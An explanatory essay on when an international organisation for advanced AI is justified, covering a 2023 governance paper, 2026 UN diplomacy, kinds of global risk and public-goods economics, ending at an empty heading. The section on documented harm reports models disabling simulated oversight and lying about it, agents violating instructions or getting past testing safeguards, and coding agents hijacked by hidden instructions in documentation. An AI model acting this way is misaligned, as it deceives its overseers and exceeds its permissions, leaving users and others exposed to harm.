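# International organisations for advanced AI: when they are justified and what makes them effective

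## The argument for an international AI organisation

An international organisation for advanced AI would be a permanent body through which governments agree on safety rules for the most capable AI systems, help one another apply them and perhaps check that everyone follows them. Researchers who propose such a body usually have an older one in mind, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, or the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets standards for air travel. In September 2026 a group of political leaders asked the members of the United Nations to explore the idea.

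*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that a governance organisation "may be valuable" if advanced AI poses global misuse and accident risks that unilateral technical defences cannot protect against. It adds that the organisation's effectiveness would depend on its membership, its governance and how it sets standards. The paper's eleven authors included political scientists, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose products the organisation would cover.

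The claim is a cautious one, and much of its weight rests on terms that the authors explain briefly or not at all.

### What the terms mean

Ho and colleagues define advanced AI as systems that are "highly capable and general purpose". They observe that models at the frontier one year are outdated and widely available the next, so the term refers to general-purpose systems at or near the best that exist at the time. A language model that writes software, answers chemistry questions and drafts contracts qualifies if it is among the best of its year, but a program that only reads X-rays does not, even if it reads them very well.

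One example can illustrate both kinds of risk, misuse and accidents. At a UN summit in November 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said that an AI company should pay if one of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) hacked a Barbadian bank, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). If a criminal told the agent to break in, the hack would be misuse, which means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. If the agent broke in while working on a harmless task, the hack would be an accident, which means harm that nobody intended, caused by a system that failed or acted against its operators' intentions. Ho (2023) adds in *Exploring institutions for global AI governance* that advanced systems may fail in ways that are hard to anticipate. The UN's scientific panel on AI made much the same distinction in June 2026 when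 it warned of catastrophic harm from AI "either on its own or due to malicious users", according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*.

Ho and colleagues never define "unilateral technical defenses". The term most naturally means technical measures that one country, or a developer under its authority, can take without other countries' agreement. Mottley also wanted such a measure. She said her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and that buyers should make this a condition of sale. Barbados would need the seller's cooperation, but not another government's. The switch would be of limited use to the bank, because cutting off customers in Barbados does little to stop an agent run from abroad.

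Defences against harm from AI can be source-side or target-side. Source-side defences apply to the model or its developer. Ho and colleagues list several such measures: training methods that restrict dangerous capabilities, risk assessments before release, security against theft of the model's parameters, and monitoring after release. Target-side defences protect whatever an attacker or a faulty system might hit, as when a bank patches its software. A country with no AI developers of its own has few source-side defences to choose from, so its safety depends heavily on how well it can protect its banks, power stations and hospitals.

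An international organisation is a standing body with members, decision rules and a staff, such as ICAO. This definition excludes treaties with no staff behind them, yearly summits and informal networks of officials. Some writers use the term more loosely. The literature review *International AI Institutions*, for example, counts groupings such as the G7 and G20 as informal organisations. By that looser definition, the world already has international organisations working on AI, and the question of whether to create one would be largely settled.

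### Four models and two objectives

Ho and colleagues identified eight functions that might be needed internationally, including safety research, standard-setting and control over inputs such as computing power, and grouped them into four idealised institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to establish a scientific position on opportunities and risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set safety norms and standards, help countries implement them and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative, run as a partnership between governments and companies, would develop or acquire cutting-edge systems and widen access to them. An AI Safety Project, modelled on the particle-physics laboratory CERN, would give leading researchers the computing power and model access for large-scale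 technical safety work.

Only the case for the Governance Organisation depends on the failure of national defences. The paper calls the objective of a scientific commission, by contrast, worthwhile in most circumstances. Governments also seem to have found a commission easier to set up. The UN General Assembly has created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and Guterres announced the appointment of its 40 experts in *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*. Such a panel can tell governments what the dangers are, but writing rules about them is a separate task.

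Ho and colleagues give the Governance Organisation two objectives, one of which is to spread and harmonise regulation. A shared standard saves each national regulator from working out the necessary safety rules for itself, puts some moral pressure on countries that have no such rules, and makes later international agreements easier to reach. Practical help with implementation lets countries with few experts meet the standard. Harmonised rules also make it easier for companies to sell across borders, and countries that meet the standard may get access to powerful systems that exporters would otherwise withhold. Ho and colleagues cite ICAO, the International Telecommunication Union and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, as bodies that do comparable work.

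The other objective is to monitor compliance. A government that is able to write strict rules may still hold back because a rival's companies would then pull ahead. It needs assurance that the rival is following the rules too, which better rules alone would not provide. Ho and colleagues describe several ways to check. Countries could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change; an organisation could review each country's regulations and enforcement, as the Financial Action Task Force and ICAO do; or inspectors could visit large data centres, an approach partly analogous to the IAEA's. Agreement gets harder to reach as the checks become more intrusive.

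The authors think the organisation should weight its objectives according to the problem it has to solve. They rate standard-setting as useful for safe development but not for managing geopolitical rivalry, and monitoring as definitely useful for managing rivalry but only possibly useful for safe development. Someone who thinks most countries are willing but unprepared will therefore want a fairly gentle body that advises and sets standards, while someone who thinks the main danger is a race between great powers will want one with inspectors.

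### The four premises

Ho and colleagues state two conditions and a conclusion. Two further steps have to hold before the conclusion becomes a reason to build anything, and these remain implicit in the original. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Some misuse and accident risks from advanced AI are global, meaning that causes in one country can do serious harm in many others.
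2. Countries cannot adequately defend themselves against these risks alone.
3. Common rules would reduce the risks more than separate national action would.
4. A standing organisation would do this better than looser arrangements, at an acceptable cost.

Premise 3 goes beyond premise 2, because countries that cannot stop a danger alone might also be unable to stop it together. Ho and colleagues come close to this worry. They expect that falling costs could eventually put seriously harmful systems within reach of a large number of actors, which would make governance much harder. Rules for a handful of companies would then achieve little. Their support for common rules is mostly evidence that separate rules work badly. AI products and the harm they do both cross borders, so national regulation may fail even within the country that adopts it, and the benefits of being ahead in AI may discourage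 governments from regulating at all. These are good reasons to doubt separate action, but they do not show that governments could write common rules that work.

Premise 4 compares an organisation with its alternatives. *International AI Institutions* describes three that require no new body. A powerful country or bloc can regulate at home, with effects that spill over to others; states can apply existing international law; or they can adapt existing organisations to deal with AI. According to the review, recent trends have often pushed states towards extending old norms or adapting old institutions rather than founding new ones. Ho and colleagues take no position on which is better, and say that either existing or new institutions could fill the roles they describe. They also acknowledge that international standard-setting tends to be slow and that states may fear inspectors will carry their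 secrets to adversaries.

The first two premises alone support the conclusion that an organisation *may* be valuable, which is all that Ho and colleagues claim. The stronger conclusion, that governments ought to create one, requires all four. An organisation could still be useful if one of the premises were false. For example, countries that could defend themselves well might still want harmonised rules to make trade easier.

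The qualification about effectiveness also bears on premise 4. Summits should be compared with an organisation that states could really set up, rather than with an ideal one that would include every important country, keep its rules up to date with the technology, and do better than almost any summit. Ho and colleagues think it may be important for the rules to reach all countries, above all those whose companies lead in AI. But they expect that like-minded countries may form a club instead, which would make decisions easier but might make it harder to bring the others in later. They say they do not know what procedures would be both legitimate and effective and also give the important parties a reason to take part.

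### The question in 2026

For some time this was a debate among researchers. *International AI Institutions* reviews 49 proposals for new AI bodies, and more have followed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an International AI Agency alongside national regulation, an agreement on secure chips and a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, but concedes that the world will not adopt such a system all at once. Governments showed less interest. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) writes that when UN members discussed the matter at their 2024 Summit of the Future, there was no support for an ambitious new structure and no money for one. He describes the current international response as fragmented and overwhelmingly non-binding.

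The proposal reached heads of government on 21 September 2026, when President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the Office of the President of Finland. Twenty-two leaders signed at the start, none of them from the United States or China. They pointed to recent cases in which AI systems had got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and they made three requests:

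- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should start from the international arrangements they already have and "explore creating an international institution" that could write standards, make verification possible and call governments together when AI systems pass certain levels of capability.

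The institution in the last request resembles the Governance Organisation of 2023 in having standards and some form of checking, but it would also convene emergency meetings. Støre compared it to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the signatories committed only to exploring it. The Call creates no UN agency, specifies no thresholds and requires no testing, as the Hindustan Times pointed out in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*.

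UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call, WAM reported in *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Two months later, on 23 November, he asked member states at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk management "within the next year", backed by "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News. The framework would include common approaches to testing, clear safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country can put these into practice.

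This does not create an organisation either. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, had said days earlier that the framework was something countries could use to build their own national safety infrastructure, not a treaty or regulation, as Global Issues reported in *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The summit's closing statement was a political appeal without firm funding, according to the German newspaper Berliner Zeitung. Guterres was asking for common rules (premise 3) but left open who would look after them (premise 4). Gill also said that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six, which bears on national self-defence (premise 2). At least some of that gap is due to a lack of money and training, which richer countries could supply without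 founding an organisation.

Some people who fear the risks do not welcome the diplomacy. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected to the Call that a global agreement takes years to negotiate while the companies carry on as before. In remarks that cash.ch reported in *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he said the European Union and the United States could bring the leading developers into line now by enforcing existing laws and holding them liable for damage. He may well be right about the speed, but under his plan Barbados would depend on Brussels and Washington to defend it for as long as they chose to.

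## What makes an AI risk global

Barbados needs foreign regulators to protect it only from dangers that begin outside Barbados. According to Premise 1, advanced AI creates some dangers of this kind. But people also call AI risks global for other reasons, some of which do little to support the case for an international organisation.

### Three meanings of "global"

An AI risk is sometimes called global because the harm crosses borders, as when someone misuses a system in one country, or a system fails there, and people in another country suffer. Sometimes "global" means that the causes can arise in many countries, so stopping them in one country doesn't stop them in the others. And sometimes it means that the harm would affect most of the world.

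A risk often has some of these features without the others. Lawyers in any country can file a brief that cites court decisions a chatbot invented, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues document in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but the harm falls on a client and a court nearby. An accident during the testing of a frontier model could damage a single foreign company, but it could start in very few places. American and Chinese companies develop almost all leading general-purpose models, according to the *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026).

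Unlike the other two features, size never occurs alone, because a harm that affects most countries must have either spread to them or started in them. A contagious disease from one laboratory could spread to most of the world. Fake nude images of schoolchildren can become a problem everywhere without crossing a border, since the culprit may be a classmate.

The case for an international organisation depends on harm that crosses borders and is serious in many countries. The harm need not affect most of the world or come from many countries. If only one country could create a danger, the others would still have a reason to want some say over it. The number of countries that could create the danger matters more for deciding which ones have to take part.

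An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision behind it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that when externalities cross borders, regulatory coordination should extend as far as they do, because nothing else can control them effectively. This is too strong, since a country can sometimes block a harm on arrival (see premise 2). But borders still matter, because a government has authority over whoever is causing a purely domestic harm, however large, and may lack it when the cause is abroad.

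*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) says that companies develop AI across several countries. Advanced chips, for example, depend on European machines, East Asian factories and American designs. This makes the industry hard for one government to regulate, but a system with an international supply chain may still harm only people in the country that uses it.

### Four reasons to cooperate

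International cooperation is complex and costly, so in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (2024), Dennis, Clare and colleagues asked which areas of AI policy would justify the effort. They assessed nine areas using four factors that give states a reason to govern together.

Cross-border externalities are the factor closest to premise 1. If part of the harm from a country's lax rules falls on people abroad, its government has too little reason to tighten them.

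Regulatory arbitrage means moving to wherever the rules are weakest. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* compares it to merchants avoiding a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast. *AI regulation*, an article on competition between regulators, describes it as a three-step game. First, a government decides whether to regulate conduct that it thinks harms its citizens. Companies then adapt their products or try to escape the rules. Finally, the government either tolerates some evasion or extends its rules across borders. ITU's *AI Governance Day* raises the concern that companies that supply computing power, as well as AI developers, might move to places with less oversight.

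Some governments are much less able than others to judge and control AI systems. The UN Panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. It also cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in major discussions of AI governance. Cooperation gives countries like these access to expertise that they could not easily build themselves.

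Interoperability means that rules, tests and records from one country work in another. *Position* (2026) argues that without common technical standards, regulators may class the same system as low risk in one country and high risk in another, and its developer may have to pay for duplicate assessments.

Dennis and colleagues sorted the nine areas into two groups:

- They found strong benefits from internationalising the oversight of compute providers (companies that supply computing power), content provenance (ways to trace where an image or text came from), model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management protocols.
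- They found lower or mixed benefits for data privacy, data provenance (records of where training data came from), chip distribution and bias mitigation.

The Centre for Future Generations, which co-published the study, suggests leaving the areas in the lower group to national governments or internationalising them less. It is surprising that chips are in this group, because Ho and colleagues counted control over computing power among the functions that might be needed internationally. Chips may be there because so few countries control the supply that they can restrict it without a wider agreement. At several steps of the supply chain, a single company has at least 80% of the world market.

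This ranking does not establish premise 1. All five areas in the top group are ways of watching or controlling AI systems, and they would help against local dangers as well as global ones. Three of the four factors could justify cooperation even if no harm ever crossed a border. Shared testing methods, for example, would still save regulators money. Finding out which risks are global requires looking at the risks themselves.

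### Five hard cases

| Case | Does the harm cross borders? | Can it start in many countries? | Could it affect most of the world? | Global under premise 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased national welfare system | No | Yes | Only if many governments each ran one | No |
| Deepfake scam run from abroad | Yes | Yes | Unlikely | One scam, no; a large industry, perhaps |
| Self-spreading malicious software | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
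| Engineered pathogen | Yes, if contagious | Yes, wherever someone has the skills and equipment | Yes, if contagious | Yes, if contagious |
| Autonomous agent that breaks into foreign systems | Yes | Yes, wherever people run capable agents | Only if many agents fail alike | Yes, if it reaches many countries |

A biased welfare system fails the test because the people it hurts live under the government that runs it. They can sue or vote, and a minister can switch it off. The case is harder if many governments buy the same foreign model and inherit the same bias, because one developer's choices could cause injustice in all their countries. This could happen because, according to the Panel, most UN members depend on AI systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. But each government would still have to adopt the system and keep using it, and could first check the results on its own claimants.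 Many welfare systems are also narrow programs that do not count as advanced AI.

A deepfake scam uses AI to imitate a real person's face or voice. Bengio and colleagues report that executives have transferred millions to such fraudsters. The harm crosses a border if the fraudster works abroad, but one company's loss is not serious harm to many countries. Thousands of scams run from the same place might together qualify as a global risk. This is hard to judge because data on how often these crimes happen are poor, and embarrassed victims may not report them.

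In this case, the victim's government most needs help from foreign police. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes standard procedures for sharing information, investigating jointly and collecting evidence, modelled on the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. A harm can therefore justify international cooperation without justifying a new organisation for advanced AI.

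Self-spreading malicious software, or a worm, is the clearest example of a global risk. It copies itself from machine to machine, and its author may be unable to confine it to one country. Worms are much older than today's AI, however, so only the additional risk that AI creates should count as AI risk. AI might help attackers find more flaws to exploit or write code that is harder to detect. Bengio and colleagues describe experimental malware that contacted an AI service while running and had it write code to evade antivirus software. This design was vulnerable because the provider could suspend the attacker's account.

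An engineered pathogen meets premise 1 only if it spreads from person to person. AI tools can also generate modified designs for toxins such as ricin, which could kill many people in one city without spreading further. Premise 1 therefore divides chemical and biological weapons, which policy documents tend to treat as a single category. A contagious pathogen is the stronger case for international action, because a failure in the least careful country would endanger every other.

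When an autonomous agent breaks into foreign systems, the victims have no authority over its operator and may not know who it is. Two governments might be able to settle a single break-in between themselves, but the problem would become global if the same fault appeared in many places at once. Developers sell the same models around the world, and agents built on one model may all fail in the same way, although Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of this in deployed systems. The leaders who signed the Call pointed to real cases of break-ins, but damage across many countries is still hypothetical.

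### Documented harm and forecasts

Two large scientific assessments appeared in 2026. Bengio and colleagues drew on more than 100 experts and on evidence published before December 2025. The UN Panel reported in July and left out military uses because its General Assembly mandate excludes them. Their agreement should not be treated as independent confirmation, because Yoshua Bengio chaired the earlier report and co-chairs the Panel, which cites that report several times. Bengio also co-wrote the 2023 paper whose premise this section examines.

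Both found more evidence of harm from cyber misuse than from biological misuse. By the end of 2025, criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real attacks. One developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people making only the critical decisions. But nobody had reported an attack that AI carried out alone from start to finish. Bengio and colleagues could not say whether AI had made attacks more common or more severe overall, since better detection could also explain some of the increase in detected attacks.

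Capabilities then improved quickly. The Panel reported that the best score on CyberGym, a test of whether AI agents can reproduce known flaws in real software, rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. One model found a 27-year-old flaw that let a remote attacker crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another used publicly known flaws to develop reliable ways to take full control of computers running Linux. With the help of advanced models, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

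Most of this work was defensive, so it is evidence of capability, not harm. It also shows why cyber risks cross borders easily. Linux runs on most of the world's servers, and an attack that works on a server in one country will probably work on a similar one anywhere else. Any estimate of how much damage attackers will do with such models is still a forecast.

For biological misuse, the possible harm is much larger and the evidence is weaker. Neither report describes an actual biological attack that used AI. Bengio and colleagues instead collected signs that AI could help with one:

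- An OpenAI model did better than 94% of experts at solving problems with virology laboratory procedures.
- In a recent study, AI systems without safeguards gave people substantial help with harmless tasks that resemble steps in acquiring a biological weapon, compared with internet access alone. Earlier studies had found small effects or none, but they had few participants and used older models.
- Researchers used a biological AI model to generate a heavily modified virus from scratch, although it infects bacteria and not people.
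- In a study of the best-performing biological AI tools, 23% had high potential for misuse, and most of those were fully open source. People in many countries can therefore obtain them.

Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 as a precaution, because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This does not prove that the models could. The Panel lists biological and chemical misuse among its evidence gaps. It says that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed, but that the extent of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic, "remain poorly understood". The reach of a pandemic is certain enough to satisfy premise 1, but AI's effect on the probability of one is not.

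Unreliable systems have already caused harm, most of it close to where people used them. Bengio and colleagues mention wrong medical diagnoses, mistakes in legal briefs and financial losses. Agents are riskier than chatbots because they act without waiting for a person to check their work. In laboratory tests, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. By July 2026 the Panel was reporting growing evidence of agents violating their instructions, and said there was no scientific guarantee that agents would follow them.

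Outsiders can also cause agents to fail. Attackers got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts by hiding instructions in documentation or code that the agents read. A poisoned file in a public code library could reach agents in any country where developers use the library.

The most extreme forecast is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it, or can do so only through enormous effort or loss. Bengio and colleagues judged in February that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities. They reported that some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others think human extinction is possible. Loss of control would clearly be global, but premise 1 does not depend on it. The evidence on cyber misuse supports the premise more firmly, because attacks have already happened and the vulnerable software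 is used worldwide.

### The case for governing AI where people use it

Some researchers think this focus on powerful models misses where most harm comes from. In Tech Policy Press' *Exploring Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, one speaker argued that safety depends more on how people use AI systems and fit them into their work than on the limits of a model on a server. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) likewise holds that risks ultimately arise from real-world use. If so, hospitals, employers and national regulators are better placed to deal with these risks than an international body.

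The Panel gives several examples that support this view. Machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Local doctors would notice that error long before an international inspector. In India, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease that causes blindness. The screening worked partly because an existing care network could treat the patients it found. Effects on jobs also differ between countries. Among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, employment has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect.

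This is convincing as a claim about most AI harm, but premise 1 is only that *some* risks are global. Local governance works well when the person who deploys a system and the person it harms answer to the same government. Ethiopia's health ministry can tell clinics to stop using a bad translator, but it cannot stop someone abroad from releasing a worm. The worm is also deployed locally, but in another country, whose government may have little reason to prioritise Ethiopian hospitals.

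Even local harms can be hard to understand with data from only one country. *The Role of Governments* proposes linking incident reports to data on how people use AI systems. When a company serves users around the world, the usage data may be in one country and the harmed users in another. This may partly explain why Dennis and colleagues rated incident monitoring so much higher than bias mitigation.

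Governments can leave most AI incidents to national authorities and pass on only the few those authorities cannot handle alone. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado propose thresholds for identifying incidents that several countries need to contain or respond to together. They say governments would first have to agree on what counts as an incident, including a pattern of smaller ones, and know who holds which data at each stage. A health ministry would still handle a prescription mistranslated at one clinic, but the same error in clinics across ten countries might need an international response.

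## When one country's defence is enough in theory

A worm released abroad can damage computers in Barbados, but Barbados may not need an international organisation to prevent this. It might be able to protect its own computers, or another country might solve the problem for everyone. Premise 2 is that countries cannot adequately defend themselves alone. The theory of public goods, which economists developed long before advanced AI existed, explains when this is likely to be true.

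### Public goods without a world government

A country that makes its AI developers more careful creates a positive externality, because people abroad become safer without contributing. That safety is a public good, which the economist Scott Barrett defines in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) as something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop others from using. His example is stargazing. One person watching a meteor shower does not spoil it for the next, and if a town dims its lights, everyone nearby gets a better view. A global public good benefits every country, including those that contribute nothing.

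This gives each country a reason to free-ride, or leave the cost to others. A national government can tax free-riders at home, but no world government can tax countries. Cooperation between countries is voluntary, so an agreement has to give each one a reason to join and comply. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists free-riding among the things that undermine collective investment in AI safety.

Target-side defences suffer less from this problem. If Barbados pays to protect its banks, most of the benefit stays in Barbados, whereas much of the benefit of making a country's AI models safer goes abroad. According to Barrett, this difference means countries are likely to spend too little on preventing bioterrorist attacks and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines. Governments worried about AI may likewise be tempted to protect their own power stations and neglect the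 safety of AI models.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that an AI catastrophe would also hit whoever caused it, so even a government that thinks only of its own citizens has some reason to be careful.

### Best-shot, weakest-link and additive problems

How much one country can do alone depends on how countries' efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer analysed this in 1983, and Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the possibilities with a city under attack. In a best-shot problem, the city has several walls and only the highest matters, so its safety depends on the greatest single effort. In a weakest-link problem, it has one wall and attackers climb over at the lowest point, so its safety depends on the smallest effort. In an additive problem, the strength of the wall depends on the total work of all the builders.

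Defending the Earth against an asteroid is a best-shot problem. One country with a spacecraft that can push the asteroid off course protects everyone, and a second, less capable spacecraft adds nothing if the first one works.

Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem, because the disease could spread again from any country where it survived. Rich countries had eliminated it at home but still had to pay for vaccination, a target-side defence, in case it came back. In 1967 smallpox killed at least 1.5 million people. According to Barrett, eradication took about ten years and $100 million in international aid, and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. The United States alone saved $150 million a year, more than the total aid. Even so, voluntary contributions were small and the campaign nearly failed. Barrett thinks this was mainly because governments did not understand how much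 they stood to gain.

Greenhouse gas emissions are an additive problem because the climate responds to the world's total, so it makes no difference which country cuts a tonne. The philosopher Jonathan Anomaly notes in *Book Review* (2009), a discussion of Barrett's later book *Why Cooperate?* (2007), that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter. A climate agreement can leave them out, whereas a campaign against smallpox had to include everyone who still had the disease. Countries usually make some cuts unprompted because the first ones are cheap. But each stops when further cuts would cost more than they are worth to its own people, and some of the polluting industry may move abroad.

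Free-riding is less tempting in weakest-link problems than in best-shot problems. A country that neglects its part in a weakest-link problem makes itself less safe, so it gains little by leaving the work to others. In a best-shot problem, if one country provides the defence, the others are protected even if they do nothing. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with volunteers and found the least free-riding in weakest-link games and the most in best-shot games.

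Weakest-link problems can also leave everyone doing very little, however. Doing more than the least careful participant is a waste, so once everyone does little, nobody has a reason to do more. Varian shows that the participant with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the upper limit on everyone's safety. When costs differ, adding participants tends to make the system less reliable, since a newcomer may have especially high costs. His analysis also suggests that participants can avoid settling for too little if one acts first and the others can see what it has done, because they will then match it up to that limit.

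The same danger can involve more than one kind of problem. Researchers in the United States developed the polio vaccines that the whole world uses, but eradicating polio requires every country to stop its spread. AI safety may be similar. One laboratory could invent a training method that reliably prevents dangerous behaviour, but the method would protect the world only if every developer of dangerous models used it.

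### Five countries and a dangerous model

Suppose five countries develop advanced AI, and each independently has a 2% chance per year of releasing a dangerous model. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of the real risk. Each country has a 98% chance of avoiding a release that year, so the chance that all five do is 0.98^5, or about 90.4%. The chance of at least one release is therefore about 9.6%.

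If one country makes its own developers completely safe, the overall chance falls only from 9.6% to 7.8%, because the other four countries still pose a risk. Reducing the chance in each of the five countries to 0.5% achieves more, lowering the overall chance to 2.5%. A sixth country with no AI developers, such as Barbados, would face the full 9.6%.

Defences in the target country change the result. Suppose a release would cost a country $100 billion if it had no defences, but its defences stop 90% of the harm. Each year with a release then costs the country $10 billion. Multiplying this by the chance of a release in a given year gives the country's expected loss, the average yearly cost over a long period.

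| Chance of a release in each country | Chance of at least one release | Expected yearly loss if defences stop 90% | Expected yearly loss if defences stop 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% in all five | 9.6% | $0.96 billion | $0.096 billion |
| Zero in one, 2% in four | 7.8% | $0.78 billion | $0.078 billion |
| 0.5% in all five | 2.5% | $0.25 billion | $0.025 billion |

When all five countries move from 2% to 0.5%, the country with 90% effective defences saves about $0.71 billion a year. If its defences were 99% effective, it would save only about $0.07 billion. Cooperation prevents the same number of releases in both cases, but each release does a tenth as much damage to the country when its defences are 99% effective.

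Lohse, Robledo and Schmidt (2007) draw the same distinction for public goods in general in *Self-Insurance and Self-Protection as Public Goods*. They observe that lighthouses and fire departments are valuable as a kind of insurance because they reduce either the probability of a loss or its size. In the example, source-side defences reduce the probability and target-side defences reduce the size.

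### When cooperation is worth its cost

The general condition needs five quantities:

- p₀ is the yearly chance of at least one release without cooperation.
- p₁ is the same chance with cooperation.
- L is the harm a release would do to the country if it had no defences.
- e is the share of that harm its defences stop.
- C is what cooperation costs the country each year, including any commercial or military advantage it gives up.

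Cooperation is worth its cost to the country when

(p₀ − p₁) × (1 − e) × L > C

The expected loss that a country's own defences don't prevent has to fall by more than the country pays.

A country can meet this condition and still refuse to act. Suppose that all five countries have 90% effective defences and that reaching 0.5% costs each of them $0.3 billion a year. If they all do it, each gets a benefit worth $0.71 billion, well above the cost. If only one does it, the total chance of a release falls by about 1.4 percentage points, which is worth just $0.14 billion to that country. If the other four have already acted, the fifth would gain about $0.15 billion by joining them, which is still less than the cost. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country would rather have everyone act than no one, but is better off not acting whatever the others do.

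At the same price, cooperation is no longer worthwhile for a country whose defences stop more than about 96% of the harm. This threshold rises as the price falls. If cooperation cost $0.03 billion a year, a country would do better without it only if its defences stopped more than 99.5% of the harm.

Defence and cooperation also compete for the same money. If the five countries stayed at 2%, a country that improved its defences from 90% to 99% would save about $0.86 billion a year, more than it would gain from the agreement. It should buy the better defences first if they work and are cheap enough. Judging that requires evidence about banks, laboratories and software.

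### Where the example is too simple

Failures in different countries may not be independent, because developers use similar methods and one undiscovered flaw could affect all of them. If the five countries always failed together, the chance of a release in any year would be 2% instead of 9.6%, but there would be five releases at once. With independent failures, the chance of two or more releases in the same year is about 0.4%. Defences that can cope with one release might not cope with five, so a country could suffer much more harm in a bad year, even though bad years would be rarer.

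Correlated failures may also be easier to prevent. If a single flaw causes them all, one country can find it and tell the others how to fix it, which makes the problem closer to a best-shot one. Common rules could instead make failures harder to prevent if they led every country to rely on the same faulty safety test.

The probabilities can also change, because governments and companies choose how much risk to run. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that a high enough risk can lead even self-interested rivals to slow down.

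Countries also differ in how careful they are. Suppose one has an 8% chance of a release and the other four have 0.5% each. The total is 9.8%, nearly the same as before, but an agreement among the four careful countries could at best reduce it to 8%. If the careless country alone improved to 0.5%, the total would fall to 2.5%. When the five countries were equal, the problem was roughly additive, because each contributed about the same amount to the total. Now it is almost a weakest-link problem, because an agreement can achieve little unless the careless country takes part.

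Some countries have less to lose. A country with a tenth as much at stake would gain only $0.07 billion from the agreement, so it would not pay $0.3 billion for it. Barrett expects that when countries differ greatly, some will have to compensate others. Rich countries did this under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, by covering the extra costs that developing countries agreed to take on.

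Putting a price on the harm may be impossible. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007) reviews a book by the American judge Richard Posner about four risks, including asteroids and bioterrorism, that could at worst end advanced civilisation. No sum of money obviously represents such a loss. If a government treats the loss as infinite, any reduction in its probability, however tiny, justifies any expense, which doesn't help the government decide what to do. Setting a limit on the probability of the event may be more practical.

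Averages can mislead even when the harm can be measured in money. If a release would do $100 billion of damage without defences, defences that always stop 90% of it leave $10 billion of damage each time. Defences that work perfectly nine times out of ten and fail completely the tenth time have the same average, but they occasionally leave the full $100 billion. A small country might recover from a $10 billion loss but not from a $100 billion one.

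Finally, one country's defences can affect other countries. Vaccinated people are less likely to pass on a disease, so a vaccination campaign also helps neighbouring countries. It can also be hard to stay safe when others take no precautions. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) gives the example of an airline that screens its own luggage but may still take on a dangerous bag from an airline that does not. The paper shows that when participants are identical, there are often two stable outcomes: everyone invests in protection or no one does. In some cases, the incentive to invest falls towards zero as the number of unprotected participants rises. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends this analysis to participants who differ from one another, and works out when some of them can tip the rest into protecting themselves by changing what they do.

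Some defences make other people less safe. A government that finds a flaw in widely used software can protect its own networks and keep the flaw secret so that its spies can use it, which leaves everyone else exposed. A laboratory that studies a dangerous virus to make a vaccine could accidentally release it. When better national defences endanger other countries in this way, the formula understates the value of an agreement.

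### How much risk is acceptable

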